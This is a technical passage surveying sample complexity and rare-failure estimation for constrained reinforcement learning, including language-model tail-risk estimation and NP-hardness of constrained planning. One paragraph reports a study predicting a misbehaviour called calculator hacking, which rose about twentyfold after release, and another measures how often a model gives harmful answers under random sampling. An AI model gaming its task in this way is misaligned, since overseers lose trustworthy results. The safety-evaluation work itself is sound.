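An estimate of CVaR at ε = 0.02 from 1,000 episodes is the average of the 20 highest episode costs. Suppose each episode under a policy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a cost of 1,000 and otherwise has a cost of 20. The policy's true CVaR is 69. There is a 37% chance that the test contains no high-cost episode, and the estimate is then 20, within a budget of 25. The estimate is 69 if the test contains one such episode and 118 if it contains two.

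A safe upper bound on CVaR also requires the designer to know the highest possible cost. By the rule of three, kinds of episode that never appeared in n test episodes could still have a total probability of 3/n. If each could cost 1,000, they could raise the CVaR by up to (3/n) × 1,000/0.02, which is 150 after 1,000 episodes. Reducing this to 5 takes 30,000 episodes, the same number needed to rule out a violation rate of 1 in 10,000.

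### How noisy is each estimate?

During training, the learner must re-estimate its limit after every batch of episodes. Tangri and Calliess compare the noise in three such estimates using relative variance, the variance of an estimate divided by the square of the true value. At a relative variance of 0.01, the typical error is 10% of the true value, and at 1 it is as large as the true value.

Each estimate depends on the episodes where the measured quantity is nonzero. For the yes-or-no cost, these are the episodes over budget, a fraction p of the batch. For CVaR, they are the episodes above the VaR, a fraction ε. Canary, which limits the mean and variance through Cantelli's inequality, uses every episode with a cost, a fraction f. In a batch of N episodes, the relative variances are proportional to 1/(pN), 1/(εN) and 1/(fN), respectively.

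If each episode independently has probability p of a violation, the number of violations in N episodes has mean pN and variance p(1 − p)N. Its relative variance (the variance divided by the squared mean) is therefore (1 − p)/(pN). With p = 1% and N = 1,000, the relative variance is 0.099, which gives a relative standard error of about 31%.

The table gives the expected number of useful episodes in a batch of 1,000, with ε = 2% and a violation rate of 1%.

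| Estimate | Every episode has a cost | Only 1% of episodes have a cost |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no cost | 10 | 10 |
| CVaR | 20 | 10 |
| Cantelli | 1,000 | 10 |

In the last column, the VaR is 0, so all three methods learn from the same ten episodes. The other 990 only add zeros to the sums Canary uses to compute the mean and variance. If 5% of episodes had a cost, Canary would learn from 50 episodes and a CVaR method from 20, so Canary's advantage would be much smaller than in the middle column.

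Even if every episode has a nonzero cost, the three rates hold only under several assumptions, one of which is that the costs of the useful episodes don't vary too much relative to their average. Suppose every episode has a cost of 1, except for one in 100, which has a cost of 1,000. All episodes count as useful, but the high-cost ones make up 99.99% of the average squared cost. The relative variance of that average is about 99/N, the same as for the yes-or-no cost at p = 1%. The Cantelli estimate is therefore stable when ordinary episodes have costs of a similar size to the bad ones, as with energy use, but not when ordinary episodes have a small running cost and a rare crash has a much larger one.

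CVaR, however, sometimes needs less data to estimate than a 1/(εN) error rate would require. If costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the worst 2% all lie between 0.98 and 1, so even a few episodes give an accurate value. Tangri and Calliess note this exception. It does not extend to the gradient, because the learner must still find out which actions lead to the worst episodes. For every policy, the relative variance of the basic CVaR gradient estimate is at least (1 − ε)/(εN). At ε = 0.02, the relative standard error is therefore at least 22% with 1,000 episodes and 70% with 100.

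### Learning a policy with a good static CVaR

A learner has to compare many policies, and the cost of doing so depends on how different they look in the data. Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, study a learner that maximises the static CVaR of total reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. There is no separate cost limit. They measure regret, which is the gap between the best achievable CVaR and the CVaR of the policy the learner used, summed over K episodes. For any learner and any ε below 0.5, they construct a problem with S states and A actions where the regret, once K is large enough, is at least

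√(S(A − 1)K/ε) / 65.

Comparing two actions shows where the 1/ε comes from. Each action earns 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The first fails in 2% of episodes and the second in 1.8%. At ε = 0.02, the first has a CVaR of 0, because all of its worst 2% of episodes fail. The second has a CVaR of 0.1, because a tenth of its worst 2% of episodes succeed. Telling these failure rates apart takes on the order of 0.02/0.002² = 5,000 episodes. Detecting the same gap of 0.1 between two actions' average rewards takes about 100 episodes, which is fewer by a factor of 1/ε = 50.

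More generally, detecting a difference of Δ in CVaR takes on the order of 1/(εΔ²) trials. A learner with S states and A actions has to make many such comparisons, so it needs on the order of SA/(εΔ²) episodes to get within Δ of the best CVaR. The hardest problems in the proof are trees where only the last step earns a reward, so every path through the tree acts like a separate action. The formula describes how the number of episodes grows, not how many a given task needs. The factor of 65 in the regret alone makes the number of episodes uncertain by a factor of more than 4,000.

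Wang and colleagues point out that a learner with low regret also provides a good final policy if the designer picks one at random from the policies it used. The designer should pick once and keep that policy, because picking again before every episode can give a worse CVaR than the average of the policies' CVaRs, as in the earlier coin-toss example.

Their algorithm keeps the remaining budget in the state, as Bäuerle and Ott do, and adds a bonus to actions it has rarely tried. Its regret matches the lower bound, apart from logarithmic factors, if the total reward of every policy has a continuous distribution whose density doesn't get too close to zero. Without this assumption, the guarantee is weaker by a factor of √(1/ε), which at ε = 0.02 means 50 times as many episodes. Counts of violations and yes-or-no collisions are not continuous, so only the weaker guarantee applies to most safety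 costs.

### Nested CVaR and the cost of caution at every step

Deng and colleagues, and also Mortensen and Talebi, study nested risk instead, for endless discounted episodes. Both assume a generative model, a simulator that can sample the next state for any chosen state and action. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. Δ is again the allowed gap to the best policy. Rewards are between 0 and 1, counted per step for nested risk and as a total per episode for static risk.

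| Source | Risk | At least this many samples | Enough samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Static CVaR | SA/(εΔ²) episodes | SA/(ε²Δ²) episodes, or SA/(εΔ²) if rewards are continuous |
| Deng and colleagues | Nested CVaR | (1 − γε)SA/((1 − γ)⁴εΔ²) steps | SA/((1 − γ)⁴ε²Δ²) steps |
| Mortensen and Talebi | Nested OCE, applied to CVaR | Proportional to 1/ε² | SA/((1 − γ)⁶ε²Δ²) steps |

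Part of the difference between static and nested risk comes from scale, because a discounted total can reach 1/(1 − γ), while the static result limits it to 1. But nested risk also makes some learning problems harder. Suppose a robot earns nothing while stuck and 1 per step forever once free, and at each step it stays stuck with probability 1.98%. With ε = 0.02, the imaginary opponent can multiply that probability by 50, to 99%. At γ = 0.99, the nested value of being stuck is then about 50, out of a possible 100. If the probability were 1.96% instead, the value would be about 66. A learner therefore has to distinguish 1.98% from 1.96%, which takes on the order of 500,000 samples of this state. The static CVaR is about 98 in both cases, since even the worst 2% of episodes lose only a couple of steps.

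The dependence on ε is less clear. Mortensen and Talebi claim that 1/ε² is the correct rate for nested CVaR, which would raise the lower bound of Deng and colleagues by a factor of 1/ε, although with a looser dependence on 1/(1 − γ). Their claim is hard to reconcile with the single-decision case, where nested and static CVaR are the same and an algorithm by Wang and colleagues learns the best action with about A/(εΔ²) samples, whatever the distribution of rewards. Over many steps, an error in each one-step CVaR can grow by a factor of at most 1/(1 − γ) in the value of a state, which increases the number of samples by powers of 1/(1 − γ) but shouldn't add another factor of 1/ε.

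The 1/ε² in Mortensen and Talebi's upper bound looks like an artifact of the proof. The bound contains the square of the largest possible penalty in the OCE formula, which is 1/(ε(1 − γ)) for CVaR. Like Hoeffding's inequality for rare violations, it doesn't account for the penalty being zero in most outcomes. Together, the results support a data requirement that grows at least as fast as 1/ε and at most as fast as 1/ε².

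Mortensen and Talebi prove that no finite number of samples is enough for any risk measure in the OCE family whose penalty becomes infinite for some losses. The worst case is one such measure, but it becomes learnable if the designer knows the smallest non-zero transition probability, p_min. Deng and colleagues show that a learner then needs about SA/p_min samples, similar to the number Castellano and colleagues' learner needs for almost-sure limits.

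### Critical states that the agent rarely visits

Without a simulator that can start in any state, the learner has to reach a state before it can learn about it. Du and colleagues show that this takes especially large amounts of data under nested CVaR. Under static CVaR, a state visited in one episode out of 100,000 can affect at most 0.1% of the worst 1% of episodes, but under nested CVaR it can determine the value of the whole policy, because at every step the opponent may raise the probability of reaching it.

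Their regret bound therefore contains the smaller of two factors, 1/√w and 1/√(ε^(H−1)), where w is the lowest nonzero probability with which any policy visits a state and H is the number of steps. With ε = 0.1 and H = 10, the second factor is about 32,000. If w is 1/1,000, the first factor is about 32 and applies instead. Since the number of episodes grows with the square of the regret factor, the learner may then need 1,000 times as many episodes as it would without this factor. The factor that depends on w also appears in their lower bound, so it is not just a weakness of the proof.

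### Chance constraints at no extra statistical price?

A chance constraint depends on the distribution of the total cost, which makes it look harder to learn than a limit on expected cost. Lu and Yi argue that the extra difficulty lies in computation and does not have to increase the amount of data. Ignoring constants and logarithms, their table of failure probabilities needs

SA · [ 1/((1 − γ)³Δ²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²) ]

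samples. The first term is the cost of finding a high-reward policy, and it is the same as in ordinary reinforcement learning without a limit. The second is the cost of making sure that the policy is safe.

The result holds under several conditions:

- The learner has a generative model.
- Each action leads to at most a fixed, known number of possible next states.
- A planner can find the best policy that passes the safety test. This is the computational problem that the argument sets aside.
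- Some policy meets the limit with a margin, so that its failure probability under the rounded test is at most ε − ρ. The guarantee compares the learner's reward with the best policy of this kind, which may earn less than the best policy that just meets the limit.

The guarantee covers every policy at once, so the learner avoids the separate tests that made 100 candidates need so much data. Suppose its estimate of each next-state distribution is within κ of the truth in KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Then the estimated distribution of whole episodes over H steps is within Hκ of the truth, whatever the policy. Pinsker's inequality then limits the error in the probability of any event, including a violation, to √(Hκ/2). An earlier analysis estimated each policy's violation probability separately, and the first term of its sample requirement was larger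 by a factor of S/(1 − γ).

Their battery experiment supports the claim for a 15% limit. With 1,500 samples per state and action, the chance-constrained learner returned a policy in 59 of 60 trials. The comparison method used the same confidence sets but limited expected cost. It returned no policy with up to 10,000 samples, because its limit was so strict.

### What the margin means for very rare violations

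A failure probability can't be negative, so ρ can't be larger than ε. Even at ρ = ε, which leaves only policies that never fail the rounded test, the second term grows as 1/ε². The next table compares this with the rule of three and Lu and Yi's validation test. The last column still has to be multiplied by SA/(1 − γ).

| Allowed violation rate ε | Clean episodes for one fixed policy | Episodes in Lu and Yi's validation test at ρ = ε | 1/ρ² at ρ = ε |
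|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 740 | 100 |
| 1% | 300 | 74,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 7.4 million | 1 million |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 740 million | 100 million |

For a problem with 100 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1/10,000, the second term is 16 trillion samples, ignoring constant factors, when the margin is half the limit. So the number of samples needed is no higher only if the margin is fairly large, which is impossible when the allowed violation rate is very small.

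Lu and Yi also prove a lower bound with the same 1/ρ², but their proof doesn't show that rare violations require this many samples. Its hard problem has many states, each with one safe action. With γ = 0.99, the safe action leads to failure with probability 0.25% per step, and every other action is slightly more dangerous. Over the 100 steps that count, even the policy that always picks the safe action fails in about 22% of episodes, and the proof sets the allowed rate at that value plus ρ. The learner has to distinguish, for example, a failure rate of 22.1% from 22.2%. This takes on the order of 1/ρ² samples because an event with a probability of 22% is almost as noisy as a coin toss.

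If the same construction used a safe action that fails in only a fraction of about ε of episodes, each sample would be less noisy, and the argument would give a lower bound of about

SA · ε/((1 − γ)ρ²).

With a margin proportional to ε, this lower bound grows as 1/ε, like the rule of three. In the example above, it is 1.6 billion samples, compared with 16 trillion for the upper bound. Rarity doesn't reduce the upper bound, because Pinsker's inequality allows the same error for an event with a probability of one half as for one with a probability of 1/10,000. For violations this rare, the two bounds differ by a factor of 10,000, and Lu and Yi's proofs don't establish which is closer to the number of samples needed.

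## How can rare failures be estimated without waiting for them?

A tester who only counts violations needs tens of thousands of episodes to check for very rare ones. With a simulator, the tester can make failures happen more often and then correct the estimate for this. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure, which is what checking a chance constraint requires.

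### Making failures common

Importance sampling runs the policy in an altered simulation where failures are frequent, and gives each failed episode a weight that undoes the alteration. Let p be the original probability of an episode, q its probability in the altered simulation, and F a number that is 1 if the episode fails and 0 otherwise. Then

P(failure) = E_q[ F · p/q ],

where E_q averages over episodes from the altered simulation. The estimate is right on average as long as every failure that is possible under p is also possible under q.

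Suppose a robot crashes if its main brake and its backup brake both fail, and each fails independently with probability 1%. The crash probability is 1 in 10,000. A tester raises both failure probabilities to 50%, so a quarter of episodes end in a crash, and counts each crash as (0.01 × 0.01)/(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.0004 of a crash. If 250 of 1,000 episodes crash, the estimate is 250 × 0.0004/1,000 = 0.0001, the correct value. Reducing the relative error to 10% takes 300 episodes, compared with a million in plain simulation.

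Now suppose the floor is icy in one episode out of 10,000, and the robot skids and crashes on ice whenever its main brake works. This roughly doubles the crash probability, to 0.0199%.

| What the tester changes | Episodes for a 10% error |
|---|---|
| Nothing (plain simulation) | 500,000 |
| Brake failures raised to 50% | 500,000 |
| Brake failures raised to 99.9% | 250 million |
| Brake failures and ice raised to 50% | 100 |

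At 99.9%, the main brake almost never works, so skids are about 1,000 times rarer than in the original simulation and each one has a weight of 990. A batch of 1,000 episodes has only a 0.01% chance of including a skid. Nearly every batch therefore gives the same estimate, about half the true value, and the tester would probably not notice the error. The settings in the last row fix this, but a tester would have to suspect already that ice causes failures to choose them.

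The ideal altered simulation would produce only crashes, in their true proportions. Every weight would then equal the crash probability, so a single episode would be enough to estimate it. Building this simulation would require already knowing that probability, which is why *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (2026) calls the choice of the altered distribution q the key design problem.

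Long episodes make the choice harder, because an episode's weight is the product of the ratios at all its steps. If a tester raises the probability of a disturbance from 1% to 5% at each of 1,000 steps, the variance of the weights is about 2 × 10¹⁴, and a few episodes can determine the whole estimate.

### Splitting a failure into stages

Multilevel splitting leaves the probabilities alone and copies promising episodes instead. The tester picks a score that measures how close an episode is to failure, such as the distance between a robot and a person, and sets several levels on the way. The first stage runs episodes until they reach the first level or end. The second stage starts new runs from the states where the successful ones reached that level, and so on. The failure probability is the product of the stage probabilities:

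P(failure) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_K.

A one-in-a-million failure can consist of six stages with a probability of 0.1 each. With 1,000 runs per stage, each stage's estimate has a relative variance of 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009. The combined estimate has a relative variance of about 0.054, or a relative error of 23%. It uses 6,000 runs, while plain simulation would need about 18 million for the same error.

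This idealised calculation assumes that the runs in a stage are independent and that every state at a given level is equally likely to lead to failure. In practice, the 1,000 runs of the second stage all start from about 100 states, and the runs of the sixth stage may descend from only a few of the original episodes. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) notes that the efficiency of splitting depends strongly on where the tester places the levels. If a motor seizes without warning in one episode out of a million, there are no intermediate levels to place, so splitting does not help.

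### Searching for failures

Adaptive stress testing trains a second agent to make the policy fail. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) describes the method as a Markov decision process in which reinforcement learning looks for the most likely failure. The second agent controls disturbances, such as gusts of wind or sensor errors, and gets a larger reward for a failure caused by more probable disturbances. Other adversarial searches look for any failure, or for the worst one.

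The probability of the most likely failure can be far lower than the total probability of failing. Suppose a drone crashes if at least 3 gusts hit it in 100 steps, and a gust occurs at each step with probability 1%. The most likely failing sequences have exactly three gusts, and each has a probability of about 4 in 10 million. But there are 161,700 of them, and together with the sequences that have more gusts, they make the drone crash in 7.9% of flights. Repeating a search for the most likely failure doesn't solve this, because such searches tend to converge on a single failure and leave the others unexplored, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024).

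### Extending the curve beyond the data

Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, can estimate the probability of failures that no test has produced. The tester records a continuous quantity, fits a curve to its highest values and extends the curve to the failure level.

Suppose a robot's grip force exceeds 20 newtons in 100 of 1,000 episodes, 25 newtons in 10 and 30 newtons in one. Each additional 5 newtons makes the event ten times rarer, so if that pattern continues, the robot should exceed 40 newtons in about 1 episode out of 100,000. But if two episodes had exceeded 30 newtons instead of one, extrapolating from the 25- and 30-newton counts would give 1 in 12,500, eight times the first estimate.

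Under fairly general conditions, the highest values follow one of three families of curves, but the theory doesn't determine how far out a dataset must reach before the curve applies. The tester therefore has to assume that the data already reach the tail and that the same process produces both the 30-newton grip and the 40-newton one. If the robot's controller becomes unstable at 35 newtons and clamps shut, the data below 35 contain no sign of it.

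*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) warns that such forecasts can underestimate the worst case for AI agents. Safety training that lowers every risk score by the same factor doesn't help, because it leaves the shape of the tail unchanged. The paper's method trains agents so that the tails of their risk scores are easier to forecast.

### Accelerated driving tests

Crashes are so rare in ordinary traffic that testing an automated car there requires driving an enormous distance. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained the other cars in a simulation to create dangerous situations for the car under test, then weighted the results to keep the estimated crash rate unbiased. According to Mcity, the University of Michigan's vehicle-testing centre, the training leaves out the long stretches in which other road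 users behave as expected and keeps the dangerous moments, such as a driver running a red light.

This also limits the problem with long episodes, since steps where the other cars drive normally have a ratio of 1 and don't add to the spread of the weights. The method was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than simulating ordinary traffic, so a test that would otherwise need 100 million simulated miles would need between 1,000 and 100,000. The researchers also drove a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks, using augmented reality to add the simulated traffic.

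"Unbiased" here means that the estimate agrees with the traffic model, not necessarily with real roads. The data behind Mcity's simulations come from sensors at intersections in Ann Arbor and Detroit, according to *Nature Publication on simulated vehicles that reduce cost and time* from CCAT, a transport research centre that helped fund the work. If drivers in another city run red lights three times as often, crashes of that type could be about three times as common there, and a faster simulation would not correct the estimate.

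### Rare outputs of language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating how often a small language model's top choice for the next token (a word or part of a word) would be one particular token when the input was random. They selected tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, measured with 4.3 billion runs. Each method could then use only 65,536 runs, so plain sampling would usually have returned zero.

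Two methods used importance sampling and searched for inputs that favoured the chosen token. A third, called QLD, split the model's internal activations into two parts, treated the parts as independent and recombined them, which turned n samples into n² artificial ones without any search. Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by QLD.

However, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them, using a formula fitted to known probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that a tester wouldn't have those probabilities. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, and QLD overestimated them. Their own method, which applies multilevel splitting to the model's activations, was less biased than QLD. But it severely underestimated some tokens because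 the distribution it assumed for the activations had the wrong tails. The ranking also depended on the penalty for errors, and QLD did better when underestimates counted much more than overestimates, which is often the right priority for safety.

Wu and Hilton also describe a case where importance sampling fails. If a model computes a cryptographic hash of its input, finding an input that leads to a given output is practically impossible, yet the output's probability is easy to calculate by treating the hash as random. Reasoning about a model's structure can therefore produce an estimate even when searching for examples fails. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) applies this kind of reasoning to simple networks, but only before training.

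Chatbots also choose their words at random, so the same prompt can produce a harmful answer once in thousands of attempts. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the likeliest token. When they drew 10,000 random answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. To estimate such rates, they altered the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then reweighted the answers to correct for this. The method matched plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

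The comparison left out requests with no harmful answer among the 10,000 plain samples, so it doesn't test the method on the rarest cases. One published estimate, 5 × 10⁻¹², is too low to check with any feasible amount of plain sampling. For the same request and model, the most harmful of 25 rewordings had an estimated rate of 1.5 in 1,000. A precise rate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how often users will get harmful answers.

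*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts splitting to text. The method pauses at intervals, sorts the unfinished answers into groups, copies answers from rare groups and drops some from common ones. It adjusts the answers' weights so that the estimate stays unbiased for any grouping, but the grouping determines how many samples it needs. On a task where the rare outcome had a probability of about 1 in 80,000, the best grouping was 2.2 times as efficient as plain sampling, while grouping by a harmfulness score alone was 0.38 times as efficient and random grouping 0.18 times.

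Even with the best grouping, the standard deviation across 40 runs was about one and a half times the estimate. The reference value came from about a million plain samples, which contained only about 13 failures, so it has a relative error of roughly 28%. The experiment is therefore too imprecise to distinguish a 1% error in the better versions from a 20% error.

### From 900 queries to 90,000

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) calculated the probability that a model produces a given harmful output for each query in a test set. They then used extreme-value theory to predict how high that probability would be for the riskiest query in a much larger set. To do this, they fitted a line to the ten highest probabilities, on a scale where a straight line means that −log(probability) follows a power law in the number of queries.

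Suppose the riskiest of 10 queries has a 10⁻⁸ probability of causing a failure, and the riskiest of 100 has a 10⁻⁴ probability. If the exponent keeps halving with each tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest query's probability is 10⁻² among 1,000 queries, 10⁻¹ among 10,000 and about 0.32 among 100,000. A failure that looks very unlikely in a small test can become likely for some query in a large deployment.

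When Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% were that close. The average error over that range was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses were very large. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

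Their largest extrapolation was about a thousandfold, while deployed models answer billions of queries. They also assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model.

### Failures outside the simulation

To make tests more like deployment, OpenAI tested new models on past conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) removed the last answer from real conversations, had the new model write another, and counted misbehaviour. They predicted that one type, which they call calculator hacking, would occur 1.7 times per 100,000 answers. After release, the rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Without those differences, their largest error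 would have been a factor of about 2.5.

More samples or better weights would not have corrected this. If the original simulator assigns a failure zero probability, its importance sampling weight p/q is zero, so it adds nothing to the estimate even when it appears in the altered simulation. Splitting can't copy an episode that the simulator never produces, and a stress test can only use the disturbances its designer included.

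Testers can estimate the chance that the next test will reveal a type of failure they haven't seen before. The Good–Turing estimator divides the number of types seen exactly once by the number of tests, so if 3 types of failure have each appeared once in 1,000 tests, the chance is about 0.3%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on this chance that stays valid however often the tester checks it and whenever testing stops. On records of real coding agents, this bound was tighter than bounds based on Good–Turing.

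The bound applies to new cases from the distribution that the tester samples, or from one that differs in a known way. If nobody tests the braking robot on ice, the bound can fall close to zero even if half of the robot's real crashes happen on ice.

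## How hard is it to compute the best policy under these limits?

If the designer knows the transition probabilities, a linear program finds the best policy under a limit on expected cost, and the program remains manageable as the number of states grows. Most of the stricter limits have no such method, even when the designer knows the environment fully, because finding the best policy under them includes the knapsack problem as a special case. The knapsack problem is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag of limited capacity.

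### Three items and a budget of 10

Suppose the bag holds a weight of 10 and there are three items:

| Item | Value | Weight | Value per unit of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 9 | 6 | 1.5 |

The best selection that fits is items 1 and 2, which fill the bag exactly and are worth 11. Item 3 looks best, but taking it leaves room for only 4 more units, and every other item is heavier than that.

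This becomes a decision process with a single state and three steps per episode. At each step, the agent takes or skips one item. The item's value is the reward, its weight is the cost and the capacity is the budget. Nothing in the environment is random.

Under a limit on expected cost, the agent may take an item with some probability between 0 and 1. The linear program starts with the item that has the highest value per unit of weight, so the agent always takes item 3, which costs 6. This leaves 4 units of expected cost, so the agent takes item 1, which costs 5, with probability 4/5 = 0.8. The expected reward is 9 + 0.8 × 6 = 13.8, and the expected cost is 10. But in 80% of episodes the agent takes both items, and the total cost of 11 exceeds the budget.

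The linear program is easy to solve because it can split an item, which a budget that must hold in every episode doesn't allow. A Lagrange multiplier doesn't help either. With a penalty of λ per unit of weight, an item is worth taking if its value per unit of weight is above λ. Any penalty low enough to make item 2 worth taking also makes items 1 and 3 worth taking, so no penalty leads the agent to take only items 1 and 2.

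### Why stricter limits are hard in general

Three items give only eight possible selections, but each extra item doubles the number, so fifty items give about 10¹⁵. The knapsack problem is NP-hard, which means that a method that always solved it quickly could be used to solve thousands of other problems quickly, and nobody has found a fast method for those. "Quickly" means in polynomial time, where the running time grows at most as a fixed power of the problem's size.

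McMahan and Zhu use this construction to show that computing the best policy under an anytime limit is NP-complete, even with one state, two actions and deterministic, whole-number costs and rewards. (NP-complete problems are NP-hard problems whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly.) Randomising doesn't make the problem easier, because a random policy never beats the best deterministic one under an anytime limit.

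Lu and Yi prove that exact planning under a chance constraint is also NP-hard for deterministic policies, even if the designer knows the model and nothing in it is random. Their costs and rewards are discounted, so they divide the reward and cost of the j-th item by γ^(j−1) to cancel the discounting. Because nothing is random, each deterministic policy always produces the same episode, and its probability of exceeding the budget is either 0 or 1. The policy must therefore stay within the budget for any allowed probability ε below 1.

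In the example with ε = 0.1, a random policy could use up the allowance by taking all three items in a tenth of episodes and items 1 and 2 in the rest. It would earn 0.9 × 11 + 0.1 × 20 = 11.9. Subtracting 0.1 × 20 from 11.9 and dividing by 0.9 gives back 11, so finding the best random policy in such problems is at least as hard as solving the knapsack.

Finding the best policy under a limit on expected cost is also hard if the policy must be deterministic. According to McMahan, Eugene Feinberg proved this in 2000. Khonji (2023), in *A Fully Polynomial Time Approximation Scheme for Constrained MDPs*, notes that the problem is hard even with only two steps. For example, a random first step could send the agent to one of 50 equally likely states, each with one item to take or skip. The expected cost is then the total weight of the chosen items divided by 50, so the designer again has to pick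 the best of about 10¹⁵ selections.

### Two budgets at once

With a single anytime limit, it is at least easy to find some policy that meets it, if one exists. The designer can compute the smallest budget each action needs and pick the action that needs the least. This method fails with two limits, because the action that needs the least of one budget can need the most of the other.

Suppose an agent loads five parcels, one per step, and chooses between two trucks for each. The parcels weigh 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4, or 30 in total, and each truck can carry 15. The agent can stay within both limits only by splitting the weight equally, with 8 and 7 on one truck and 6, 5 and 4 on the other. Deciding whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums is NP-hard, and McMahan and Zhu use this to show that finding even one policy that meets two anytime limits is NP-hard too.

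Accepting a slightly worse reward, the usual compromise, doesn't get around this either. A fast method can't guarantee even 1% of the best reward under two limits, because it would first have to find a policy that meets both.

### Whole-number costs

These proofs rely on costs that can add up to an enormous number of different totals. If there are few possible totals, we can add the remaining budget to the state and solve the problem with ordinary backward induction.

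In the three-item example, an agent with 5 units left before item 2 should take it and earn 5. With 10 units left, it should skip item 2 and take item 3, which earns 9. At the start, the agent should take item 1, which leaves 5 units and leads to a total of 6 + 5 = 11, compared with 9 for skipping it. The table needs at most 11 budget levels per step, even with 50 items.

McMahan and Zhu show that if each cost is stored with k bits, the total cost under a single limit can take at most H · 2^(k+1) different values over H steps. With 1,000 steps, that is about half a million values for 8-bit costs and 8.6 trillion for 32-bit costs. They note that their exact method technically takes polynomial time on any real computer, because real computers use fixed-precision numbers, but that it can require too much computation to be practical.

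Many benchmarks are among the easier cases to compute. If a task uses up its budget of 25 in whole units, the remaining budget can take only 26 values. An anytime limit then multiplies the number of states by 26, and most of the difficulty comes from the robot's own states.

### A small overrun, or a small loss of reward

When costs are finer, McMahan and Zhu round each one down to a multiple of some unit, which leaves fewer possible cost totals. The best policy for the rounded problem earns at least as much as the original's best policy, but it may exceed the true budget by up to one unit per step.

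Rounding down to multiples of 2 changes the weights in the example from 5, 5 and 6 to 4, 4 and 6. Items 1 and 3 now appear to weigh 10, so the method selects them and earns 15. Their true weight is 11, which exceeds the limit by 1. The guarantee allows an overrun of up to 3 × 2 = 6.

If the budget must hold exactly, the designer can first subtract the possible overrun from it. In this example, that leaves a budget of 4, so the method takes only item 1 and earns 6, while the best selection earns 11. Smaller units reduce this loss but make the table larger.

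McMahan and Zhu tested the approach on problems with one state and random costs between 0 and 1. With an allowed overrun of 10%, the version that might exceed the budget and the version that never does earned similar rewards, even in the worst trials. The first earns at least the best reward possible within the budget and the second can't earn more than that, so both were close to the best.

The exact method took about a minute for 15 steps. The rounded one took 2 seconds for 100 steps when the cost could exceed the budget by 10%, and less than a thousandth of a second when it could reach twice the budget. But the budget in these tests was at least as large as the number of steps, so the agent could take every item. The tests measure how long it takes to fill the table and don't show how well the method handles a tight budget.

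Rounding the rewards avoids the overrun. McMahan's 2024 method finds the lowest cost needed for each level of reward. In the example, a reward of 9 needs a cost of at least 6, a reward of 11 needs 10, and a reward of 15 needs 11, so the highest reward with a cost of at most 10 is 11. When there are too many reward levels to list, the method rounds them down, which loses a little reward but never breaks the limit. It handles a single limit, which can be on expected cost, on the total cost in every episode, or on the running total at every step, and it always uses deterministic policies.

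The algorithm's running time is polynomial, but the powers are high. The bound grows with the seventh power of the number of steps and the fifth power of the number of states, and halving the allowed loss in total reward multiplies it by eight. For 10 steps, 10 states, 4 actions, rewards of at most 1 per step and an allowed loss of 1, it comes to about 4 trillion operations, ignoring constant factors. This is only an upper bound, and McMahan leaves open whether a much faster method exists.

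### Local transitions and mixed limits

Khonji gives a similar approximation method for deterministic policies, which also covers a chance constraint on entering failure states. It assumes that transitions are local, meaning each state shares possible later states with only a small, fixed number of other states at the same step. The method divides a target reward among the possible next states. If these share no later states, it can choose the best actions for each separately, but if two of them lead to the same later state, one action there has to serve both targets. The locality assumption holds for a rover that commits to one of several separate valleys, but not for a robot that can reach the same corridor from every room.

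A chance constraint on accumulated cost is harder. McMahan's 2024 paper excludes it because even finding one policy that meets such a limit is NP-hard. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) avoids this difficulty by computing a policy that earns at least as much as the best one within the limits, but may exceed those limits by a small amount the designer chooses. Matching lower bounds show that this type of guarantee is the best possible unless all problems in NP have fast solutions, which most researchers doubt.

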